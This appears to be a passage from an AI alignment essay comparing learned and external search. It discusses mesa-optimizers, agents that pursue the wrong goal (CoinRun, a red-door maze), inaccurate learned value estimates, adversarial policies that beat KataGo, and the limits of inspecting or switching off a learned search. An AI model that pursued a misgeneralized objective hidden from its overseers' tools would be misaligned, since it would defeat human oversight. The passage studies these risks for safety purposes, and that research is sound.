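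The CoinRun agent complicates this argument because it failed by staying very close to its past behaviour. It ran to the right, as it had in every training level, but familiar actions can have bad results when the environment changes.

One reader also objected that we can describe any behaviour as following a distribution, so the description doesn't make a system harmless. The same reader pointed out that Millidge discusses mesa-optimizers only in a postscript, although a direct optimizer inside an amortized network would undermine the argument. Another reader noted that in reinforcement learning, extra computing power mostly provides more experience. An agent that explores enough will come across the harmful solutions that a direct optimizer would have found, and removing them from its data could be as hard as removing them from a search. Millidge's argument therefore seems strongest for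 a model that imitates a fixed, carefully chosen set of examples.

### Hand-written search with learned values

Hubinger and colleagues suggest hard-coded search as one way to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Programmers would supply the search algorithm, and the network would supply only the objective. But the objective is what went wrong in the red-door maze, so the network might still learn the wrong one.

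Most external searches depend on learned values because they can't follow every line of play to the end. Suppose a blue door is eight moves away and a red chair is three moves away. The program gives a reward of 1 for a door, but the network has learned to value red things, so it estimates 0.9 for the chair and 0.3 for the corridor that leads to the door. A five-move search doesn't reach the door, so it picks the chair, but an eight-move search finds the real reward of 1 and picks the door.

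A deeper external search can correct a learned value, whereas deepening a learned search for red things would only make it better at finding them. But the correction requires a simulator and a program that recognizes doors. While the rules of chess define checkmate precisely, a robot might need another network to recognize a door, and that network might also have learned that doors are red.

Learned values do make this kind of mistake. The CoinRun agent had a second network output, called the critic, that estimated future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that having a coin there made no discernible difference. A tree search guided by these estimates would probably have ignored the coin too.

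A search that relied on the critic might not even have pursued the same wrong goal as the policy. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so the search might have stopped there.

More search does not reliably fix bad estimates. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that repeatedly picking the highest estimate tends to favour moves whose values are too high by chance. A deeper search can therefore magnify errors, although this is not common in practice. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that MuZero's predicted values for Go became less accurate the further ahead it looked, but that averaging them over the search tree made the errors much smaller, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Averaging wouldn't help if the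 network overvalued every red object, because those errors would all be in the same direction.

Good results can also hide inaccurate value estimates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) used games with known solutions to check learned values exactly. An AlphaZero-style system learned substantially less accurate values than a simpler method that used no tree search in training, though tree search still helped turn values into good moves.

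The Go program KataGo, which combines a network with tree search, has a weakness that persists even when it searches extensively. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that can beat KataGo even when KataGo uses 10 million search visits per move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used per move in training. One of the researchers learned the opponent's strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

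Changing what the search aims for sometimes helps more than searching longer. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) tested planners that used a learned model of the world. On every task, two rounds of search towards an intermediate target worked better than 30 rounds towards the final goal.

### What engineers can inspect, switch off and test

With an external search, engineers can record every option the program considered and the score it gave each one, but they may not know why the network produced those scores. With a learned search, they first have to find the options in the network's activations. They may not find a separate objective there, since the Sokoban network uses the same activations for a path and its value. Barnett warned that tools for finding a single objective could miss a policy made of many rules. Hubinger expected such rules to be fairly easy to read and worried more about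 objectives that change in response to the system's own optimization.

Engineers can switch off an external search or limit its depth, and measure how much worse the system gets. The remaining policy may have learned its habits, including bad ones, from the search. A learned search has no such switch, and although researchers can disrupt the activations that seem to carry it, they may damage other abilities or miss a second mechanism. Limiting the length of a language model's reasoning restricts the search it can write down, but not any search within a single forward pass.

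The difference could be easiest to overlook when a system gets extra computing time. A reactive network without memory gives the same output for the same observation however long it runs. The Sokoban network solved more levels with extra computing time, and a network with the wrong objective could also get better at pursuing that objective. In the red-door maze, a searching agent with little time might find no red object and seem harmless, then find one several rooms away when it has more time. Engineers therefore need to test a system with as much computing time as its users can give it.
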